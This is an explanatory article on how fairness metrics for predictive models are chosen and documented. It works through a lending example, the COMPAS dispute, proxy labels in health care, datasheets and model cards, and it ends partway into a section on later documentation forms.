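# Documenting and governing the choice of fairness metrics: datasheets, model cards, review processes and the evidence on their effects

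## Why a fairness metric has to be chosen for each use

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to predict who will repay a loan, do well in a job or commit another offence. A fairness metric is a number that compares how such a system treats different groups or individuals, or the errors it makes about them. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or age on which unfair differences are a concern. Researchers have defined dozens of these metrics, as Bell, Bynum and colleagues note in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), and a system can satisfy one while failing another on the same data. Often no redesign will satisfy them all. Someone therefore has to choose which metric to use, and a sensible choice depends on the application context: the decision being made, the people it affects, how much each kind of error harms them, and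 the law that applies.

The difficulty is older than machine learning. Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) that researchers working on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair test, then showed that the definitions could not all be satisfied at once. Since then, models have come to be used in many more decisions, and standard documents and review procedures have appeared that could make the choice of metric visible.

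### One lender, two groups

Most fairness metrics are calculated from a confusion matrix, a four-cell table that sorts people by what the system predicted and what was actually true. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay, and approves a loan when the prediction is positive, meaning repayment. A true positive is a repayer who gets a loan, and a false positive is a non-repayer who gets one. A false negative is a repayer the lender rejects, and a true negative is a non-repayer it rejects. Groups A and B each submit 1,000 applications.

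| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Repayers approved (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Repayers refused (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Non-repayers approved (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Non-repayers refused (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
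| Share of approvals that are correct | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome, here the share that would repay. The selection rate is the share that receives the favourable decision. The true positive rate is the share of repayers who the model predicts will repay (400 of 500 in A, 160 of 200 in B), and the false positive rate is the share of non-repayers who it predicts will repay (100 of 500 in A, 40 of 800 in B).

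Whether this lender is fair depends on the metric. It fails by a wide margin on demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. The impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate, is 0.40 for group B. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The lender passes on equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates, because a person who would repay has the same chance of a loan in either group. It also passes on predictive parity, which requires positive predictions to be correct equally often across groups. It fails on equal false positive rates, because a non-repayer in group A is four times as likely to get a loan as a non-repayer in group B.

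There are arguments for each of these metrics. Demographic parity can be measured from the decisions and group memberships alone, without knowing who would have repaid. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, regard this as its great practical advantage, because trustworthy outcome data are often scarce. (The lending table assumes we know whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real lender knows.) The best-known objections come from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by picking creditworthy people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it picks the same percentage of each group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ, which is hard to defend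 if people accept the outcome itself as a fair basis for the decision.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity as an alternative, along with a stricter condition, equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. A perfect predictor satisfies both. But any flaws in the recorded outcomes carry over to both conditions, and neither adjusts for a low base rate in group B, even if that rate reflects past exclusion from credit. Predictive parity matters most to whoever has to act on the prediction, because without it the risk of default on an approved loan would depend on the applicant's group.

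In practice, the choice of metric does not follow any one of these arguments. In *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide*, Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 studies that measured a model's fairness. Equal opportunity appeared in 11, demographic parity in 10, equalized odds in 8 and predictive parity in only 3. Barr and colleagues note that the three most common metrics are easy to calculate from the confusion matrix, but this is a weak reason to prefer them in any particular case.

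### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The lender cannot fix its failures without giving up something it now gets right, as some short arithmetic shows. A group with N members and a base rate p contains pN repayers and (1 − p)N non-repayers. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

The number of true positives is TPR × pN. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives; with a PPV of 0.80, that is one bad loan for every four good ones. The number of false positives is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of non-repayers, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

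FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group A this comes to 1 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and for group B to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.05, as in the table. Chouldechova (2017) published the relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, writing TPR as one minus the false negative rate. It holds regardless of how the model works. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only p/(1 − p) differs on the right-hand side, so their false positive rates differ in exact proportion to it.

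If the lender nevertheless wants equal false positive rates, it could raise B's rate to 0.20 while keeping the true positive rate at 0.80. It would then approve 160 repayers and 160 non-repayers in B, and half of B's loans would default, compared with a fifth of A's. Alternatively, it could keep the PPV at 0.80 in both groups and lower A's false positive rate to 0.05, but A's true positive rate would then fall to 0.20, and 300 people who would have repaid would lose their loans. If the lender instead wants equal selection rates, a rate of 0.50 would require it to approve 500 people in B, where only 200 would repay, so at least 300 of those loans would default. At a rate of 0.20, it could approve only 200 people in A and would have to turn away at least 300 of A's 500 repayers. Each of these policies is fair by some published metric, but they distribute loans and defaults to quite different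 people.

The conflict disappears if base rates are equal. It also disappears if every approval is correct, because (1 − PPV) is then zero and so is the false positive rate in both groups. The third exception is a system that approves no repayers at all, which would be useless.

Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a matching result for scores, using three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, among people with a score of 70%, about 70% in each group have the outcome. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for people who don't have it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The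 theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so it also applies to scores given by a panel of human loan officers.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a related reason, which Bargh and colleagues prove in a few lines. A group's selection rate equals p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). That product is zero only when base rates are equal or when TPR equals FPR, and a lender whose TPR equals its FPR is no more likely to approve people who would repay than people who would not. Smola and Smola show that if the two groups' data differ at all, a system can satisfy every fairness criterion on any finite list and still violate some other criterion. According to them, this holds even when base rates are equal. Adding metrics to a report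 therefore leaves less room for unfairness but cannot show that none remains.

Bell and colleagues argue that these theorems matter less than people suppose in practice, where nobody insists on exact equality. They allowed false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV to differ by up to five percentage points between groups, and found that many combinations of values remained possible when base rates were less than about 20 points apart. They then searched five real datasets for selections of people that met all three conditions. They found such selections at every size they tried in a Taiwanese loan dataset, where the base rates of men and women differed by 3.3 points, but found none in data from a German-language exam in Ukraine, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils differed by 18.4 points.

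This qualification matters, and an organisation with similar base rates should check whether it faces a conflict before announcing one. But the search used the true outcomes to select people, so it showed that suitable selections exist without showing that a model working from applicants' features would find them. The choice of tolerance, like the choice of metric, is also a value judgement. The lender in the example has a gap of 30 points, which is outside the comfortable range.

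Another way to try to avoid the choice is to adjust the data until the base rates match. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites work by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data this way. The traditional metrics then appeared to show parity, but an absolute disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from audit studies.

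### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Here "positive" means a prediction of high risk, so a false positive counts against the defendant, whereas in the lending example it gave the applicant a loan. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and compared them with new arrests over two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that 45% of Black defendants who were not rearrested had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, the tool had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

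Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica's own tables support this, showing that 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with such scores were rearrested. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) also argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in the tool.

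The two sides were using different metrics on the same scores. Chouldechova put the rearrest rates in the data at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With that gap, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates. She also calculated that for Black defendants to have the same false positive rate as white defendants, at the same positive predictive value, the tool would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested.

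Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a processing error that had raised the two-year rearrest rate in ProPublica's dataset from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error affects the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so it does not undermine ProPublica's central finding. A deeper problem, which Chouldechova raises, is that an arrest is only a proxy for an offence. Police fail to identify many offenders, and if they catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another, every metric that relies on recorded arrests may mislead.

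Both metrics were calculated correctly, and which one to prefer depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a hypothetical rule that gives high-risk defendants the longest sentence in the permitted range and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of the two groups then differ by the length of the range multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a range of twelve months and ProPublica's figures, Black defendants in this category would get about two and a half months of extra punishment on average, so the false positive rate matters a great deal under such a rule. Other agencies use risk scores to decide who gets support. The same model with the same errors would need a different metric there, because a false negative means that someone who needs help doesn't get it, while a false positive only gives help to someone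 who doesn't need it.

### What documents and review can add

Practitioners often leave this reasoning unstated. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) describes a standard routine in which a practitioner selects a metric, computes it as a single number on a test set and compares it with a fixed threshold such as four-fifths. For small groups, that number may be mostly noise. Even when it is precise, a reader who sees only one metric cannot tell what the others would have shown or why the practitioner did not use them.

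Datasheets, model cards and governance processes could supply what is missing. A datasheet answers a fixed set of questions about how and why a dataset was made and what it should be used for. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from the sheets that accompany electronic components. A datasheet could establish whether the data contain what a given metric needs, such as group membership and reliable outcomes. A model card, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents as the counterpart for models, is a short document on a trained model's intended use, evaluation results and limits. Developers can use it to name the metric and record the metric justification, meaning the reason this metric, rather than another, suits the application. A governance process is a set of rules for who chooses the metric, who reviews the choice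 and when it becomes final. It could give people affected by the model's errors a say before the results are known.

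## How dataset documentation shows which metrics the data can support

Each fairness metric needs particular data. Demographic parity needs only the system's decisions and people's group memberships. Equal opportunity also requires knowing who truly has the outcome, including among the people the system rejected. Predictive parity also needs the true outcome, but only for people who received a positive prediction. A dataset that lacks the data a metric needs can't support that metric, however well it would suit the application. Readers of a datasheet can find such gaps before anyone trains a model.

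Gebru and colleagues arranged their questions in seven parts that follow the life of a dataset. They recommend that creators read all the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change the plan. Answers in every part affect which fairness metrics a developer can use, although Gebru and colleagues were not writing about those metrics.

| Part of the datasheet | What the creators describe | Consequence for fairness metrics |
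|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Purpose, creators and funders | If the dataset's outcome differs from the one that matters for the decision, error rates answer the wrong question |
| Composition | Labels, subpopulations and their sizes, missing values, errors, representativeness | Without outcome labels, demographic parity is the only common metric left; without group membership, nobody can compare groups directly |
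| Collection | Whether people reported the data, someone observed them or a model inferred them; sampling, dates and consent | Uneven sampling distorts selection rates and predictive parity; guessed group membership blurs every comparison |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Removed records, merged categories, survival of the raw data | Nobody can compare groups after a merger unless the raw data survive |
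| Uses | Past uses, unsuitable uses, features that could lead to unfair treatment | A warning about a label rules out the metrics that depend on it |
| Distribution | Who may obtain the data, and under what restrictions | An outside auditor needs group membership and outcomes to recompute a metric |
| Maintenance | Corrections, updates, limits on how long data may be kept | A correction can invalidate earlier results, and deleting attributes prevents later checks |

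The Adult dataset, drawn from a 1994 US census survey, shows why a dataset's purpose matters. Its creators built it to benchmark machine learning on predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) call this task contrived and note that a model's measured fairness is very sensitive to the $50,000 threshold. A researcher can calculate true positive rates on Adult, but no one receives a loan or a job as a result of the prediction, so it is hard to say how equal rates across groups would benefit anyone.

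### Whether the label means what it seems to

Error rates compare predictions with a label, the outcome that the dataset records. The COMPAS labels are arrests. Fabris and colleagues point out that a tool with equal true positive rates on these data is therefore fair only with respect to recorded arrests.

A hypothetical example shows which metrics are most distorted when arrests are used to measure reoffending. Two groups of 1,000 people each contain 500 who reoffend. A tool flags 70% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, so its actual error rates are equal. Police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in group A but only 40% in group B, regardless of whether the tool flagged them. The recorded true positive rate is still 0.70 in both groups. However, the people without an arrest now include reoffenders whom police never caught, 100 in A and 300 in B, and the tool flags 70% of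 them too. The recorded false positive rate is therefore 170/600, or 0.28, in A and 310/800, or 0.39, in B. The share of flagged people who reoffend is 0.78 in both groups, but it appears to be 0.62 in A and 0.31 in B.

An auditor with these data could defend a comparison of true positive rates but not the other two. Even that comparison depends on the assumption that arrests are unrelated to the features the tool relies on. If police concentrate on people with long records and the tool relies on record length, the true positive rate is also wrong. A datasheet that describes how the label was produced lets the auditor judge whether the assumption is reasonable.

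The best-known case of a misleading label comes from American health care. Health systems use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra attention from nurses and doctors. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical spending and did not use race. Spending served as a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for what one wants to predict, in this case the need for care.

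Obermeyer and colleagues knew they could not expect every fairness metric to hold at once, and they chose calibration because it fitted how the hospital used the scores. They found that the algorithm was well calibrated for spending but poorly calibrated for health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they faced more barriers to getting care, so an accurate prediction of spending understated their needs.

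To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of those above the 97th percentile when the model predicted total costs, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic conditions model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

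The 26.7% is the better guide to what a new label can achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available to a model in advance. A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since someone who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, so the evidence for the disparity does not depend on diagnoses alone.

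An accurate datasheet entry such as "total medical spending" would not have exposed the problem unless the reader also asked whether spending reflects need equally well in each group. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about this, whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes an attempt to test labels with little data, a method called AEquity. It compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels in a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. The method is meant to flag a biased label and help developers select a fairer one before they build the full model.

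### Which groups the data can compare

A developer can calculate a group metric directly only for attributes in the data, and many attributes are missing. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 36 tabular datasets that researchers use to study fairness. None recorded religion, although every anti-discrimination law and human rights charter in their comparison protects it. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but none of the reviewed experiments used this information as a protected attribute.

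An attribute that seems to be present in a dataset may not be usable. The German Credit dataset contains loans from the 1970s, and one of its columns combines sex with marital status. The original documentation implied that each code in this column referred to one sex, but one code covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex. A report corrected the error in 2019. Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 publications using the dataset nevertheless reported extracting sex or gender from it, and Fabris and colleagues found articles that made the mistake years after the correction. A correction helps only those who see it and understand what it implies. Boyd's 2021 experiment, in which engineers received a datasheet, is relevant for this reason.

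Researchers also remove or merge groups that the data do contain. The COMPAS dataset has six racial categories. Of 69 publications that used it, 59 gave enough information for Simson and colleagues to work out how they had handled race. One kept the data as they were, 38 removed some groups and 20 merged groups. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59, and no publication that altered the data kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups. A reader who sees only "equal opportunity by race" could not know that these defendants had been removed or merged into another group.

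Some of the gaps have legal causes. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing special categories of personal data, including religion and health, with some exceptions. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits what employers may ask about disability. The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires companies to collect data to detect discrimination, but it does not cover religion. Gebru and colleagues add that many creators assemble datasets from websites and social media, where they cannot ask people about their demographics or obtain consent.

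The privacy concerns are reasonable. Fabris and colleagues note that the public COMPAS files list defendants' race and criminal history alongside obvious identifiers, so identifying the defendants is trivial. But the law is not the only reason protected attributes go unused. Simson and colleagues found that researchers seldom treat socioeconomic status as a protected attribute, even though datasets often include it.

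Several proposals address the privacy problem without compulsory disclosure. Simson and colleagues suggest campaigns in which people donate sensitive data with meaningful consent, and partly synthetic datasets that do not expose real individuals. They also point to methods that estimate disparities without access to protected attributes. Dataset creators can sometimes obtain totals when individual records are unavailable. Gebru and colleagues give the example of emails from the energy company Enron, where figures exist for the workforce as a whole but not for each employee. Workforce totals can show whether a sample is lopsided, but they cannot be used to calculate a true positive rate for each group, because that requires linking each person's group to an outcome and a prediction. Estimating group membership makes this link possible but introduces errors, which the datasheet should describe.

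### Whether base rates carry over

A test dataset often contains a different mix of outcomes from the population the system will serve. This affects some metrics much more than others. Suppose a lender's model has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20, and half the people in the test data repay. Rearranging the earlier relation between PPV, the base rate p and the true and false positive rates gives:

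PPV = (p × TPR) / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

If half the applicants in the dataset repay (p = 0.50), PPV is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. If only a fifth of real applicants would repay, PPV falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.16) = 0.50, and the selection rate falls from 0.50 to 0.32. The true and false positive rates do not change if the repayers and non-repayers in the sample resemble those in the real population. A developer could therefore rely on this dataset for equalized odds but not for predictive parity. If the creators sampled the two groups differently, the test data could show predictive parity that disappears in use, or a gap that would not exist in use.

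German Credit also has this problem. Fabris and colleagues report that its creators deliberately included extra bad loans to balance the outcomes. A developer who knows the sampling rates can correct for this by weighting the records, and the answers to the datasheet questions on collection should include these rates. A worse problem is that the dataset includes only people to whom the bank had granted a loan. Weighting these records cannot show how many rejected applicants would have repaid, unless one assumes that they resemble the accepted ones. A lender that wants to claim equal opportunity for all applicants needs evidence from outside the dataset, such as the repayment records of rejected applicants who later borrowed elsewhere.

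Where and when the data were collected matters for the same reason. The COMPAS data come from one Florida county, and the German Credit data come from one regional bank half a century ago. A developer can use the sample, dates and later updates recorded in a datasheet to judge how much to trust the old base rates, and whether to measure them again before promising predictive parity.

### How many people a comparison needs

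Even a good label and a representative sample are of little use if a group is too small. For two groups with true positive rates p1 and p2, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference d = p1 − p2 is:

d ± 1.96 × √[p1(1 − p1)/n1 + p2(1 − p2)/n2]

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of people in each group who truly have the outcome. Suppose the true positive rates are 0.80 and 0.70, and each group has 50 such people. The square root is √(0.0032 + 0.0042), or about 0.086, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.17. The interval for the difference runs from about −0.07 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with anything from a small advantage for the second group to a severe disadvantage. Reporting only "no significant difference" would be no more informative than reporting only a ten-point gap.

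Each group would need at least 143 people with the outcome for the margin to fall below ten points at these rates. With a base rate of 0.20, that is about 715 people per group. A margin of five points would require about four times as many.

The relevant count is the number of people without the outcome for false positive rates, the number with positive predictions for predictive parity, and the number in the whole group for demographic parity. A group of 250 with a base rate of 0.20 has 50 people with the outcome. If selection rates in two such groups were 0.50 and 0.40, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 0.01 to 0.19. The same dataset can therefore detect a ten-point gap in selection rates but not in true positive rates. This limit on the evidence is not a reason to prefer demographic parity, though a team that wants a clear result may be tempted to do so.

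Gebru and colleagues ask creators to describe how subpopulations are distributed in the dataset, but they do not explicitly ask how many people in each one have the outcome. The Dataset Nutrition Label, a more quantitative format that Fabris and colleagues describe, can show this because it reports joint distributions of variables. Small groups remain difficult with either format. Simson and colleagues suspect that worries about unstable results are one reason researchers merge or drop small groups, and recommend reporting the uncertainty instead. The formula above is also least reliable for very small groups, and checking many of them makes it more likely that at least one gap will arise by chance.

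### What undocumented choices do to results

Two teams can use a dataset with the same name and measure different things. Simson and colleagues reviewed 280 experiments in 142 publications. Of the 262 experiments that involved a prediction task, they could not reconstruct what the model was predicting in 41 or the protected attributes in 23. For half, they lacked enough information about the input features or had to guess. Source code could have answered many of these questions, but it was available for only 108 of the 280 experiments.

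They then tested whether the missing details mattered, using records of a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing. Nine publications had used this dataset in seven different ways, with different versions of the file, different protected attributes (age, job or marital status) and different cutoffs for dividing age into two groups. The researchers trained 13 models under each of the seven set-ups and ranked them once by F1, an accuracy score that combines the true positive rate with PPV, and once by how far they departed from equalized odds.

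The models' F1 rankings were similar across set-ups, with an average rank correlation of 0.75 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation), but the average for their fairness rankings was 0.04. In one comparison, the second-fairest model under one set-up was the second least fair under the other. A team choosing the fairest of the 13 models could therefore pick almost any of them, depending on set-up decisions that its report might not mention.

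Some of this instability in the rankings is expected and not an error, because a model that treats age groups similarly may not do the same for married and single people. The result is still a reason for researchers to report the protected attribute and how they divided it into groups, since readers otherwise cannot tell which groups were compared. The reviewed publications date from 2021 or earlier, but Simson and colleagues found largely the same practices in a smaller check of work from 2023. They did not study companies, whose practices may differ.

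Fabris and colleagues found 226 datasets in 558 articles on fairness, but Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35, while more than 100 datasets appeared only once. They describe the field as having a documentation debt because some datasets are poorly documented and others have good documentation that does not reach the people who need it. They wrote short descriptions of all 226, covering the labels, the sensitive attributes and the fairness tasks each dataset had been used for. A developer can use these to find data that fit the application, instead of choosing a famous dataset and accepting whatever metrics it supports.

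### Speech, health and machine-readable formats

General questions can miss facts that matter in a particular field. For written language, Bender and Friedman introduced data statements in 2018, which cover the language variety and the demographics of the speakers and annotators. Annotators matter because their judgements often become the labels. If they misread a dialect as hostile, a filter for abusive posts may have equal error rates when measured against those labels but still block harmless posts.

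Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making*, added datasheet questions for recorded speech. Creators should give the hours of speech, the number of speakers and the number of words, broken down by combinations of speakers' identities where appropriate. The number of speakers affects precision, because fifty hours from five people are weak evidence of how a system will perform for everyone with their accent. Creators should also say where the transcripts came from. Some use an existing speech recogniser to save money, and its errors can then enter the new dataset as correct transcriptions. A developer who compares error rates across accents using those transcripts would be measuring agreement with the older system.

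Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues reviewed 220 speech datasets and found that fewer than 10% were balanced by gender and age. They do not think every dataset should have to be balanced, because that would penalise researchers who put great effort into recording minority languages. They also recommend that speakers report their own demographic details and agree to their release. But when Reid and Williams (2023) examined the documentation for nine voice datasets in *Right the Docs*, they found that only two described speakers' accents and only one described their ages. For most of the nine, a developer could not compare speakers by accent or age.

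In *Metric Hub*, Becker, Oppelt and colleagues (2026) collected 60 metrics of data quality for medical machine learning, with a card listing each metric's uses and pitfalls and decision trees to help users choose among them. The choice of an accuracy metric depends mainly on whether a ground truth exists, such as repeated measurements or a reference standard. Other trees cover noisy labels, dataset size, the balance of outcomes and changes in the data over time. Becker and colleagues urge users to record why they chose each metric and what thresholds they set. These data-quality metrics can show that a label is too noisy or a sample too unrepresentative for a particular fairness metric, but a hospital would still have to choose which fairness metric to use.

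Other formats make the documentation readable by software. In *Croissant*, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) describe a shared vocabulary for datasets, built on the Schema.org terms that search engines already use. It covers general information (such as the name and version), the source files, the structure of the records, and what the fields mean for machine learning. An extension adds information relevant to responsible AI. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), people can find Croissant datasets through ordinary data search engines and load them directly into common machine-learning software.

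This could prevent some of the confusion over versions that Simson and colleagues found. Software could also warn a developer that a dataset has no field for disability, or that a group has only 50 members. People would still have to judge whether medical spending is a fair measure of need. Gebru and colleagues rejected automating the writing of datasheets because they wanted creators to think about their answers and change the dataset if necessary. It would be sensible to use software for counts and versions but have people explain the label.

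### What a datasheet leaves open

Gebru and colleagues include no question about which fairness metric to apply. They come closest in the part on uses, where they ask whether anything about the dataset could lead to unfair treatment and what a future user could do about it. A creator could answer both questions fully without mentioning a metric. They also say that a datasheet does not prove that the data measure what they are supposed to measure (construct validity), although it may contain enough information to show that the data do not.

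The omission makes sense because creators cannot foresee every use of their data, and, as the COMPAS dispute showed, the choice of metric depends on the use. A bank can learn from a datasheet that its repayment records contain no rejected applicants and too few people over 70 for a reliable comparison, but it still has to decide which type of error matters more.

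## How model cards and fairness reports record the metric

Once a bank has decided which error matters most, it can record the metric and the reasons for choosing it in a model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed these one- to two-page cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to report results separately for each group (disaggregated evaluation) and to explain why they chose those metrics and groups.

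### The nine sections and how they connect

| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, training methods (including any fairness constraints), licence and contact |
| Intended use | Main uses and users, and uses the model does not suit |
| Factors | Groups, instruments (such as cameras) and environments that may affect performance; which of these the card reports, and why |
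| Metrics | Performance measures, and why the developer selected them over others; decision thresholds, and why; how the developer estimated uncertainty |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, the reason for choosing them, and any preprocessing |
| Training data | The same details where possible, or at least how groups are distributed in the data |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for combinations of factors |
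| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and who might suffer them, and steps taken to reduce them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, further tests needed, and what an ideal test dataset would contain |

The metric in a model card should follow from the sections before it. A lender would first state under intended use that the model decides applications for personal loans. From that, it can work out whom the errors affect and which groups to list under factors. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish the factors that could matter from the ones a card reports, and ask developers to explain any difference. A lender that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity would have to say so here, so that readers don't assume it looked for a gap and found none. The choice of metric then depends on what the model produces and how people will use it.

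Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting four error rates for a model that gives yes-or-no answers. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the model labels positive, and the false negative rate is the share of actual positives that it labels negative. The false discovery rate is the share of positive predictions that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of negative predictions that are wrong. A model satisfies equal opportunity if its false negative rate is the same across groups, and predictive parity if its false discovery rate is the same across groups.

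In the earlier lending example, all four rates are 0.20 for group A. For group B, the false negative and false discovery rates are also 0.20, but the false positive and false omission rates are 0.05. A reader of a card with these eight numbers could see that the groups match on two rates and differ on two, but not which match the lender was aiming for. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask developers to say which rates they prioritized and why, and give the example of surveillance, where operators may care most about missed detections, while the people being watched may care most about false alarms.

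The choice of decision threshold, the cut-off above which a score counts as a yes, also needs a reason. If the lender lowered its cut-off, it would approve more applicants who would repay and more who would not, and this could create a new gap in true positive rates between groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a slider to digital cards so readers can see the results at other cut-offs.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also asks for results for combinations of groups, because checking one attribute at a time can miss serious discrimination. It cites a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory work. But the secretaries were all white women and the Black factory workers were all men. Hiring rates by sex and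 by race could both have looked acceptable even though a Black woman had no chance of a job.

### What the two example cards report

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards. The first describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. Its intended uses include drawing cartoon smiles on pictures, finding smiling photos automatically and describing images to blind people. The card reports the four error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Overall, it also missed a larger share of men's smiles than women's.

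The card discloses that it could not report results by race or skin type, which it lists as relevant factors, because the test photographs come from CelebA, a dataset of celebrities without labels for either. Its reasons for the metrics are weaker. According to the card, the four rates cover the errors in a confusion matrix and correspond to published definitions of fairness, but this would be true of any model that gives a yes or no. The card does not identify the most important error, which probably differs between the intended uses. Wrongly detecting a smile does little harm in an app that collects fun moments, but it could mislead a blind person about how someone is reacting. The card's reason for the cut-off of 0.5, that all four error rates fall between 0.04 and 0.14 there, also has little to do with users.

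The second card covers the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service from the Google-linked company Jigsaw that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Jigsaw intended it to help human moderators, not replace them. The factors are words for groups that people often attack, with a focus on sexual orientation, gender identity and race. The metric is pinned AUC, a variant of AUC. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Pinned AUC compares comments that mention one group against a background of comments about others, so a model does badly if it gives high scores to harmless comments just because they contain the word "gay".

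This card gives more specific reasons. The test comments are artificial, made by putting different identity words into the same templates. The card explains that real comments about some groups contain more abuse than comments about others, which would make the comparison unfair. It also states that the templates cover only a small set of very specific comments. The first version of the classifier performed poorly on "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and the fifth performed more evenly. Pinned AUC does not depend on a cut-off, which suits a supplier whose customers may each set their own. But it does not show a website how many harmless comments about gay people the classifier would flag at the site's chosen cut-off.

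Mitchell and colleagues accept that a model card's reliability depends on the people who write it, and they doubt that any standard format could prevent misleading results, at least in the near term. They also recommend outside audits.

### Later forms ask for more detail and fewer reasons

Some newer forms are much more precise than model cards about how fairness was measured, but none of those described here has as direct a question about why one metric was better than another.

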